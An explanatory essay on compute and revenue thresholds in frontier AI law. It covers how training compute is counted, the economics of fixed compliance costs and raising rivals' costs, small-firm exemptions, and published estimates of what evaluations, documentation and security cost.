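# Compute and Revenue Thresholds in Frontier AI Law and Who Bears the Compliance Costs

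## What the thresholds measure and which duties they trigger

Frontier AI laws require developers of the most capable AI models to test those models for dangerous abilities, publish documents about them and guard them against theft. Most of these laws apply only above a threshold. A compute threshold covers a model, or the company that built it, once training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A revenue threshold limits duties to developers whose yearly revenue exceeds a set sum. The European Union relies on a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. California combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue threshold of $500 million.

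In the opening findings of SB 53 (2025), California's legislature said it aimed to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Whether a threshold achieves that depends on what counts as small. A ten-person company that trains modest models for one trade falls far below every threshold. A company with a few hundred employees, a billion dollars of investors' money and almost no sales can train a model close to the best in the world, and is small only compared with OpenAI or Google. Most of the argument over thresholds is about whether they spare such near-frontier developers or impose the same compliance costs on them as on the largest companies.

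### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, and the laws base their compute thresholds on this total. FLOPS, with a capital S, often means floating-point operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.

A large language model's total training compute can be estimated from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from).

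Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, or four. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide this formula for developers checking whether they have crossed a threshold, and accept estimates within 30% of the true figure.

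Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a convenient example, because the company published both quantities in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reported the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half of California's. A model of this size is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but does not count as a frontier model under California law.

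Llama 3 is a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token, so the formula counts them all. Newer mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, and usually only those active parameters are counted. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this practice. Counted this way, a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens would have a training compute of 6 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. A dense model of the same size trained on the same text would come to 1.2 × 10^26, above California's threshold.

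Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of the European Commission's worked examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. On those assumptions, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours to reach and California's threshold of 10^26 takes about 56 million. At an assumed round price of $2 per chip-hour, reaching the EU's threshold costs about $11 million, which a startup can raise in a single funding round, and reaching California's costs about $112 million.

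Building a competitive model costs much more than that, because the legal count leaves out much of the work. Under the EU's guidelines, a developer counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the private generation of synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It can leave out failed experiments, exploratory research, safety testing and the training of any larger model whose outputs are used to train the new one (distillation). California counts the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which had a reported cost of only $6 million, although the computing that led up to it seems to have cost far more.

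### What compute and revenue stand in for

Lawmakers use training compute because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and developers can estimate it without waiting for test results. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and the most suitable approach at present. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for the state's governor, and added that policymakers should be able to change the metric as well as the threshold value.

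Training compute has become a weaker proxy since then. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, argued in *Beyond FLOPs* that a compute threshold will always catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, since distillation and leaner designs achieve similar abilities with fewer operations. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to a company clarification relayed in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

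Laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders have trouble checking which models cross the thresholds. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, but the true numbers could be rather different.

The group of developers that a fixed compute threshold covers can also change without an amendment. Computing gets cheaper, so each year companies with less money can afford to cross the threshold. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach a given capability with fewer operations and stay below it. As a result, a near-frontier developer with excellent methods may fall outside the law even though its model is more capable than that of a covered developer that used more chips to make up for weaker methods.

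Revenue measures how much a company sells. It is a reasonable guide to who can pay for compliance out of earnings, but it misses money raised from investors. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product has no revenue. California includes the revenue of affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large. It also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company meets the test with a delay. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework that could cover a well-funded laboratory without sales, based on its spending. Above 10^25 FLOP, the framework would apply to developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development.

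### Evaluations, documentation and security

A developer's obligations increase sharply when it crosses a threshold, a jump often called a cliff. These obligations differ from law to law, but nearly all involve evaluations, documentation or security.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and what could go wrong. A developer might check whether the model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, or whether it can break into computer networks unaided. The cost depends largely on who runs the tests. California lets developers test their own models and asks large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part. Illinois made outside evaluation mandatory in SB 315, according to CSIS. Anthropic's proposal would require every covered developer to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator and give that evaluator access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted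 risk reports.

Documentation covers everything a developer must write down, publish or send to an authority, including incident reports. Every developer above California's compute threshold must publish a short report with each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer, which is one that also exceeds the revenue threshold, must write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it yearly and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. In the EU, developers must notify the Commission when they are developing a systemic-risk model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

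Security means preventing theft of the model, above all its weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with enough chips run a copy. The EU requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for systemic-risk models. Anthropic's proposal is more demanding as written. It would require a security program that covers the whole development environment, and regular simulated attacks on weights, training infrastructure and defences against insiders.

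### Fixed and variable cost

These duties apply to a developer or a model, and almost none apply to individual sales, so much of their cost is fixed. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, costs about the same whether a thousand or a hundred million people later use it. Screening users' requests for misuse is a variable cost, since twice as many requests need roughly twice as much screening.

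The distinction decides how heavily a rule weighs on companies of different sizes. Write F for the yearly fixed compliance cost, R for revenue and v for the variable cost per dollar of revenue. Compliance then takes up a share of revenue equal to

F / R + v

Only the first term depends on the developer's size. Suppose, for illustration, that F is $5 million. That is 50% of revenue for a developer with $10 million in revenue, 1% for one with $500 million, and 0.05% for one with $10 billion.

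The formula leaves out some differences in compliance costs. Some costs recur with every release, so a company that releases six models a year pays more than one that releases a single model, regardless of revenue. Security costs grow with the number of offices, data centres and people who have access. California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. For them, the legal requirement costs only what it adds to existing practice, while a newcomer may have to start from nothing. A near-frontier developer with one model and one office has less to test and guard, so its F is probably smaller than a large developer's. But the burden would be equal only if F were smaller in proportion to revenue, which seems unlikely when the large developer sells a hundred times as much.

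### Who pays in the end

The company that must comply with the law bears the legal burden, but the final burden falls on whoever ends up poorer as a result, which may be someone else. Economists draw the same distinction for taxes. A shopkeeper sends the sales tax to the government, but customers pay much of it through higher prices.

Who bears an AI developer's compliance costs depends partly on whether those costs are fixed or variable. A variable cost makes each additional customer more expensive to serve, which gives the developer a reason to raise its price. Customers pay a larger share of the cost when they have few alternatives. A fixed cost does not change the expense of serving another customer, so in the short run a developer that already charges the most profitable price gains nothing by raising it, and its investors bear the cost. A fixed cost can affect customers later if it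 leads a developer to delay a model, leave the market or never enter.

The law can also raise costs for rivals, including those it exempts. Anthropic concedes in its proposal that there is not yet a mature industry of independent evaluators. If the largest developers hire the few good ones, everybody else waits longer or pays more. Business customers may also come to expect the documents that covered companies publish and ask exempt suppliers for the same. A large company might even welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs.

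### Compute against revenue

Sorting developers by compute and revenue together shows where the disagreement lies.

| | Revenue below the line | Revenue above the line |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute above the line** | **The disputed cell:** near-frontier developers with large training runs and few sales | The largest developers, such as OpenAI |
| **Compute below the line** | Most startups and university laboratories | Large companies that train smaller models or build on other firms' models |

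Few people dispute covering the largest developers, which can afford the duties and already perform many of them, or exempting ordinary startups. Large companies with small training runs cause some concern now that efficient models have become so capable. The main dispute is over developers with high compute and low revenue. Supporters of covering them argue that a stolen or misused model does the same damage however little its developer earns. California's legislature partly accepted this argument when it found that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Opponents argue that the fixed cost of compliance takes a larger share of revenue (F / R) when a developer earns less.

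Which developers fall into the disputed category of high compute and low revenue depends on the compute threshold. A developer with few sales and a model that used as much training compute as Meta's would fall into it under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but not under California's 10^26. The rules for this category also differ. The EU's presumption applies regardless of revenue, California imposes lighter duties, and Anthropic's proposal would exempt such a developer until its research spending passed $1 billion a year.

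| Rule | Compute line | Revenue or spending line | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Above 10^25 FLOP | None | In application since August 2025 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | In force since January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue | Signed December 2025; effective January 2027 | CSIS; Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn |
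| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue | Bill, as of June 2026 | CSIS |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | None in FLOP | Over $5 million of compute on a model and over $100 million in 12 months | Bill, as of June 2026 | CSIS |
| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion research and development | Proposal, June 2026 | Anthropic |
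| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million of compute on the model | Vetoed September 2024 | CSIS |

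## How a fixed compliance cost can help the firms that pay it

A law that adds to a company's costs can still raise its profit if the law weakens competitors, because the company can then charge more or sell more. Economists worked this out first for variable costs such as wages, and later for fixed costs.

### From coal wages to regulation

The idea goes back to the economist Oliver Williamson's 1968 analysis of *Pennington*, an antitrust case about an industry-wide wage agreement in American coal mining. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) summarised his argument that the agreement raised costs more for small, labour-intensive producers than for the dominant companies, which relied more on machines. A related lawsuit, *Ramsey v. United Mine Workers of America*, concerned the wage agreements of the 1950s, which included a fourfold rise in the payment per ton to the union's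 welfare fund. The plaintiffs alleged that the increases suited large companies, which could offset them by mechanising, and that the union knew smaller companies could not pay.

Salop and Scheffman turned the idea into a general model. A dominant firm sets the price, and a fringe of small firms sells whatever is profitable at that price. If something raises the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), the fringe sells less at any given price, and some of its customers turn to the dominant firm. The dominant firm gains if the price it can get for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. That price rise equals

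rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + demand elasticity / (rivals' supply elasticity × rivals' market share)]

The elasticities measure how strongly buyers and rival sellers respond to price. Suppose rivals have half the market, demand elasticity is 0.5 and rivals' supply elasticity is 2. The term in brackets then equals 1.5, so a rule that adds $3 to rivals' marginal cost lets the dominant firm charge $2 more. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $2 to its own average cost.

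Raising rivals' costs is cheaper than predatory pricing, where a company sells at a loss to drive others out. The dominant firm does not have to lose money first, and it can profit even if no rival leaves. One example in the 1983 paper is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, later showed that the effect on total welfare is uncertain. Customers usually lose, but total welfare can rise if production moves from high-cost rivals to a lower-cost dominant firm.

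*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) applies the model to regulation and finds that a group of firms gains from a rule if the market price rises by more than the group's average cost does. A fixed cost raises average cost but not marginal cost, so by this test it generally appears to be a loss for every firm that pays it. The exception, given in a footnote, is that a fixed cost can keep new firms out and hold the price up, because a company deciding whether to enter a market considers its whole cost, including the fixed part.

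They also explained why potential entrants make the easiest targets. An established rival has already sunk money into the industry, so it has more to lose than an entrant and will spend heavily to defeat a rule that threatens it. Suppose one rule would bring its supporters 100 and cost their opponents 80, while another would bring 90 and cost 50. If the supporters must outspend the opponents to win, the first rule leaves them with only 20 and the second with 40.

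### When every firm pays the same fixed cost

*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a company can profit from raising every firm's fixed costs, including its own, if the increase pushes out a competitor.

A higher fixed cost can raise the profits of the firms that remain in a market if it drives out a competitor. Suppose identical firms each earn 9 before fixed costs when there are three of them, 5.76 when there are four and 4 when there are five. If the market has settled at four, the fixed cost must be at least 4, since otherwise a fifth firm would have entered. Each of the four therefore keeps at most 5.76 − 4 = 1.76. Now suppose one of them gets the fixed cost raised to 5.76 for all. Four firms can no longer make a profit, so one leaves, and each of the other three keeps 9 − 5.76 = 3.24.

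This works because going from four firms to three raises each remaining firm's profit by more (3.24) than going from five to four (1.76). Hviid and Olczak show that profit per firm is a convex function of the number of firms in most standard models of competition among a few firms. The strategy can be profitable even if the company's own fixed costs rise by more than its rivals', or if it is somewhat less efficient than the rival it drives out. They list regulation as a practical method because compliance costs typically do not depend on output.

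If firms are identical, it is unclear which one will leave the market. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals should expect the company that raised the costs to stay, since otherwise it would have had no reason to raise them. Frontier AI firms are far from identical, and the weakest is the most likely to leave.

### Three incumbents and one weaker rival

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on whether the rule covers the rival. It uses the Cournot model, in which each company chooses how much to sell and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. The price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold. The highest price any buyer would pay, less the cost of making a unit, is 12 for each of three incumbents and 11 for a slightly less efficient rival. Every company also has a fixed cost of 2.

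**Before the rule.** A company's markup, the price minus its unit cost, is 12 (or 11) minus total output. Selling one more unit earns the company that markup but lowers the price of everything else it sells by 1 per unit. It therefore stops when its quantity equals its markup. Writing Q for total output, each incumbent sells 12 − Q and the rival sells 11 − Q. Adding up the four gives

Q = 47 − 4Q, so Q = 9.4

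Each incumbent sells 12 − 9.4 = 2.6 units at a markup of 2.6, and the rival sells 1.6 at a markup of 1.6. Profit is quantity times markup, less the fixed cost:

Incumbent: 2.6² − 2 = 4.76
Rival: 1.6² − 2 = 0.56

**The rule covers everyone.** Now add a compliance cost of 1 for each company. Because it is fixed, it does not change how much anyone wants to sell. If all four stayed, each incumbent would earn 3.76 and the rival would lose 0.44. So the rival leaves, and the incumbents, who make money either way, do not. With three companies,

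Q = 36 − 3Q, so Q = 9

Each incumbent now sells 3 units at a markup of 3 and earns 3² − 2 − 1 = 6.

If the rule exempts the rival, the rival keeps its profit of 0.56 and stays in the market. Output and price don't change, and each incumbent's profit is 3.76 after it pays the compliance cost.

| | No rule | Everyone covered | Rival exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies selling | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total output | 9.4 | 9 | 9.4 |
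| Incumbents' markup | 2.6 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Each incumbent's profit | 4.76 | 6 | 3.76 |
| Rival's profit | 0.56 | Leaves | 0.56 |

The incumbents' duties and costs are the same in the last two columns. A compliance cost of 1 raises each incumbent's profit by 1.24 if the rival is above the threshold and lowers it by 1 if the rival is below it. Covering the rival therefore increases each incumbent's profit by 2.24.

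Whether the incumbents gain also depends on the size of the cost. Below 0.56, the rival can pay it and stay in the market, and every firm earns a little less. Between 0.56 and 2.24, the rival leaves and the incumbents gain. Above 2.24, compliance costs the incumbents more than they gain from weaker competition.

### When the incumbents do not gain

In the example, the incumbents benefit only if the rule covers the rival, the rival's margin is thin, the rival leaves the market once it starts losing money, and no other firm takes its place. Otherwise, the compliance cost is an ordinary burden on the incumbents.

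A law can give smaller firms lighter duties instead of a full exemption, as California does for developers below its revenue threshold. If lighter duties cost the rival in the example 0.3, it still makes 0.26 and stays, and the incumbents earn 3.76, just as they would under a full exemption. If the duties cost 0.6, the rival leaves. Coverage can also change as a company grows. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, a 2026 commentary on Anthropic's proposal, objects that a startup can experiment below the threshold but comes under the rules when it becomes a credible threat. If so, an exemption protects a rival only until it begins to take the incumbents' customers.

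A margin is thin here if it is small compared with the compliance cost. If the rival were as efficient as the incumbents, all four would earn 2.76 after paying for compliance, and none would leave. For near-frontier developers, the relevant comparison is between the compliance cost and the cost of building models. The $5 million compliance cost assumed earlier would add less than 5% to the $112 million cost of a training run at California's threshold. That would probably drive out only a developer that was already close to giving up. Compliance costs may also fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) predicts that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. If automation cut the cost in the example from 1 to 0.5, the rival would stay.

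The assumption that the rival will exit is the most doubtful one in frontier AI, because investors often fund losses for years in the hope of later profits. Suppose the rival in the example expects to match the incumbents' unit cost in a few years. Until then it loses 0.44 a year, and afterwards it earns 2.76. Ignoring interest, one year of those profits covers six years of losses. Investors who believe the forecast will keep the company going, and until it catches up each incumbent earns 3.76, less than before the rule. The same compliance cost could force a developer out if money is scarce and it is struggling to close its next funding round.

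The result in Hviid and Olczak applies to costs that a company avoids by leaving the market, but a developer that has already paid to secure its systems may be unable to recover the money by quitting, so it may carry on at a loss. The remaining companies might then compete less fiercely instead of driving each other out. Hviid and Olczak cite a laboratory experiment by Durham and colleagues in which participants facing large fixed costs used price signals to try to soften competition.

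The last assumption is that nobody replaces the rival. A newcomer with the rival's unit cost would lose 0.44, so the compliance cost that removes one weak competitor also keeps out others like it. But a newcomer as efficient as the incumbents would earn 2.76 and would want to enter, and its entry would reduce each incumbent's earnings to 2.76 as well. How easily such companies can enter frontier AI is disputed. Some economists and antitrust scholars have warned that the industry may be a natural monopoly, because training is expensive, answering a question is cheap, and more users bring more training data. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects that view. If it is right, incumbents that lose one rival can soon expect another. If the industry is a natural monopoly after all, each departure matters more, although compliance would then be a small obstacle compared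 with the cost of training.

### Whether to exempt small firms

Exempting the rival keeps it in the market, but that alone does not make the exemption good policy. *Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004), an economic analysis by a law professor, sets out when small-business exemptions are worthwhile.

The case for exempting small companies is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on them. Bradford's examples of these costs include finding out what the law requires, drawing up forms and training staff. Large companies can also employ specialists, while the owner of a small one may do the paperwork. Small companies can narrow the gap by hiring outside firms that spread the work over many clients, as providers of standardised pension plans do.

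Bradford compares these costs with the harm that regulation prevents. As before, F is the fixed compliance cost, v the variable cost per dollar of revenue and R revenue. Let b be the harm that the rule prevents per dollar of revenue. Regulating the company costs more than it is worth if F + vR is greater than bR, which means that the law should exempt companies with

R < F / (b − v)

If F is $5 million, b is three cents and v is one cent, the exemption should end at $250 million in revenue.

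The main objection comes from Richard Pierce, another law professor, who argued that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford answered that some exemption still makes sense. However harmful small firms are for their size, the total harm a firm causes approaches zero as its size does, while the fixed cost of regulating it stays the same.

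That answer is weaker for frontier AI if size means revenue, because a developer's sales do not limit the damage from a stolen or misused model. Let H be the harm prevented that does not depend on revenue. The condition becomes

R < (F − H) / (b − v)

With the same numbers, an H of $3 million lowers the exemption from $250 million to $100 million, and an H of $5 million removes it. Halving a 1% annual chance that a model causes $1 billion in damage is enough to bring H to $5 million. People who agree on what compliance costs can therefore disagree about whether to exempt near-frontier developers, because they disagree about how likely such accidents are.

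Bradford advised measuring size by whatever increases the benefits of regulation, or by a proxy that is easier to observe. For a minimum wage, that means hours worked, and for pollution, the amount discharged. For dangerous capabilities, training compute is a flawed proxy, but it fits this advice better than revenue does.

Between full coverage and exemption, lawmakers can also choose tiers, which Bradford discusses, in which duties grow with firm size. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same approach in data protection. But every size threshold adds costs, because regulators must enforce it, companies must work out whether they are above or below it, and some will stay small to remain below it. Bradford concludes that these costs lower the size at which an exemption should end, and can rule out an exemption altogether.

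Companies just above an exemption can bear the heaviest compliance burden for their size. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) found that the share of payroll spent on compliance peaks at around 500 employees. Fortune (2024) explained that some rules exempt smaller businesses and that larger ones can afford dedicated compliance staff. A near-frontier developer with a few hundred employees is close to that peak.

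Bradford also rejects the idea that a rule is wrong simply because it puts small firms out of business, and the Cournot example gives this some support. Customers are better off with the exemption, which keeps the rival in the market. The gap between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay totals 44.18 with the exemption and 40.5 without it. But customers' gains and company profits together come to 56.02 with the exemption and 58.5 without it, because the rival's fixed cost of 2 is an expense for society too and the incumbents could have made many of its sales more cheaply. These totals leave out any harm the rival's product might do and any new ideas it might bring. In frontier AI, either could easily outweigh the difference of 2.48.

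### Motive and effect

In the example, the incumbents profit when the rule covers every firm, whether they lobbied for it, opposed it or ignored it. Their motives are a separate question, and the evidence on motives is better for other industries than for AI.

In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) studied more than 20,000 American lobbying reports. They classified some by hand as supporting or opposing stricter rules and trained a machine-learning model to classify the rest. In an article about the research, they report that a firm at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter regulation than a firm at the 25th. The link is stronger in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs are mostly fixed. Their opening example is the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Philip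 Morris, the market leader, supported the law, while smaller cigarette makers fought it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

The paper gives the same explanation as the Cournot example. A fixed cost hurts every company directly, but the survivors gain when the least profitable companies close. The paper also tests whether large firms wanted to shape the rules, signal quality or improve their reputation, but none of these motives accounts for the link between a firm's size and its position on regulation. Companies with heavy debts and specialised equipment tended to oppose regulation, since adapting costs them more.

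In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, no firm lobbies for a rule that raises only variable costs. But in some markets with a few large sellers, incumbents can gain from such a rule. In the Cournot example, an extra cost of 1 per unit would also drive out the rival, raising each incumbent's profit from 4.76 to 5.56. The fixed cost would still be better for the incumbents, leaving each with a profit of 6.

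Arguments differ on whether AI companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warned that developers might lobby for limits on computing power or for safety standards that exclude newcomers. It noted that the heads of Google and OpenAI had asked for more regulation, and that Google, Microsoft and others had pressed the European Union to regulate companies that build on AI models instead of the companies that make them. The EU lobbying looks more like an attempt to avoid costs than to impose them on rival developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to protect themselves from competition, and that industry can come to dominate its regulator without any corruption. *Law Proofing the Future*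 (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who made the stronger claim that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, but adds that this does not make all regulation futile or malign.

Salop and colleagues pointed out that the same regulation may help the public and enrich some of the firms it covers, so showing that it does one does not rule out the other. Under the limited test they proposed, self-interest of this kind can explain a rule only if the rule could plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring those firms extra profit.

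The Cournot example suggests that a company trying to drive out near-frontier rivals would want the law to cover them and would oppose exempting developers with little revenue. Support for such an exemption is therefore some evidence against that motive, although a company might also accept one to get a bill passed, or because the rivals it fears earn too much to qualify. Evidence about motive doesn't establish how the law affects the company. In the example, a company that backs universal coverage purely for safety still gains 1.24 when the rival leaves, and one that hoped to drive the rival out still loses 1 if lawmakers exempt that rival.

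## What evaluations, documentation and security cost

Whether compliance can push a near-frontier developer out of the market depends on its cost, and few figures have been published. Most are a guess at how many staff a duty would take, multiplied by a salary. They are rough, but good enough to distinguish duties that cost a few hundred thousand dollars from security measures that could cost far more.

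### The Future Society's estimate of 2023

The Future Society, a non-profit, published the most detailed estimate in December 2023, just before the final round of negotiations on the AI Act. Its memo, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, put the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The percentage was highest for the smallest models.

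The memo estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest text then under negotiation. For internal evaluations, The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months to test a model of 10^24 FLOP. Three would work in operations or law at €200,000 a year each, and two would be researchers at about €425,000 each, for a total of about €362,500. Each tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the work by a third, so a 10^26 model costs about €644,000 to test.

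For an outside evaluation, the assumptions were ten expert-days a month at $3,000 a day, the time of one and a half of the developer's own staff, and €30,000 in flat fees. The experts and the developer's staff together come to about €62,000 a month. A model might also fail and need a second evaluation. If p is the chance of failure, then

expected cost ≈ (1 + p) × (€30,000 + €62,000 × months)

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a 10% chance of failing a one-month evaluation, which gives an expected evaluation cost of about €101,000. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the evaluation takes three months and the chance of failure is 90%, so the expected cost is about €410,000. Documentation and a quality management system (the company's written procedures for checking its own work) add €360,000 regardless of training compute.

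| Training compute | Compliance cost | Total investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

Investment grows 33-fold from the top row to the bottom, while the compliance cost less than doubles. On these assumptions, compliance is close to a fixed cost for each model.

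The Future Society called the costs "negligible" and recommended stricter binding rules for models from 10^24 FLOP upwards. Some assumptions in its memo raise the estimated compliance cost, such as using San Francisco salaries for a European law. However, the memo greatly lowers that cost as a percentage of development spending by charging the full purchase price of the chips to a single model (25,000 chips at $12,500 each for GPT-4), on the grounds that cloud companies often could not supply large enough clusters. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million. The same compliance cost is about 9% of that, or about 2% once the memo's €41 million for a year of staff is added to the rent.

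The estimate is also out of date because it predates the final Act and the Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply. The law firm Houthoff's guide, *AI Act*, lists four extra duties for systemic-risk models: evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and ensuring cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure. The memo contains no estimate for protecting model weights, so its percentages cover little more than testing and paperwork.

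### Why estimates for high-risk applications do not carry over

The Future Society took the €360,000 for documentation and quality management from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated costs for a "high-risk" AI application, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than for a frontier model. The assessment put technical documents at €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system at about €330,000. The Future Society reasoned that a general-purpose model is harder to document but that the draft required less of its developer. It assumed, without measuring either difference, that the two would offset each other.

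The developer of a high-risk application can test how well and how fairly it serves its intended purpose. A frontier developer has to look for unintended dangerous abilities in fields as far apart as virology and hacking, each of which needs its own specialists. It also has to worry that a foreign intelligence service will steal its model, which is not normally a concern for a company selling recruitment software.

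Totals for the whole economy mislead in the other direction. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, discusses estimates that California's new privacy rules would cost several billion dollars. They are that large because they multiply a modest cost per business by up to 52,326 businesses. But the reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed for frontier developers under President Biden would have covered no more than 15 companies.

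### Staff time for documents

The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule included one of the few official estimates of the work a frontier AI requirement would involve. Companies with advanced models or very large computing clusters would have reported to the department every quarter and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. Officials expected this to take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage California's privacy estimates used for lawyers, that is about $34,000 a year per company.

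Three trade groups objected that 5,000 hours was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart took the results, which also covered the privacy rules, as a sign that officials underestimate compliance costs. The evidence is weaker for the frontier rule, since one answer was below the official figure and another was close to it. Official estimates can be badly wrong in both directions. A 2018 review by Congress's audit office found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

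In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) repeated the exercise for New York's RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025, when the bill still required regular outside audits. The chatbots estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in later years. At the lawyers' wage, the first year would cost $108,000 to $283,000. These figures are chatbots' guesses and exclude auditors' fees and the computing used in tests. Even the highest estimate, though, is fewer hours than two full-time employees work in a year.

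The documents California requires are probably cheap to write as well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, notes that the bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage risk but sets no particular standard for doing so. A developer that already publishes a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model, can put the required details there. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would probably have cost more than writing all the documents.

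Other duties continue whether or not a company releases anything. A large frontier developer has to review its framework, send the state risk summaries, normally every three months, and run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger, so even a company with few customers needs someone on call.

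Taxpayers also bear part of the cost. The California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis includes the state Justice Department's forecast that enforcement will cost $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff. The forecast does not include developers' costs.

### Outside evaluations and audits

An outside evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks whether the company does what it promised. Neither service has a settled market price.

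*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines what drives the cost of such a review. Reviewers charge for their time, so fees rise with the length and complexity of the work. The company also loses the time of employees who sit for interviews, lawyers who supervise access to confidential documents, and managers who negotiate the terms. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review, and the paper concludes that reviews may be too expensive for smaller AI companies.

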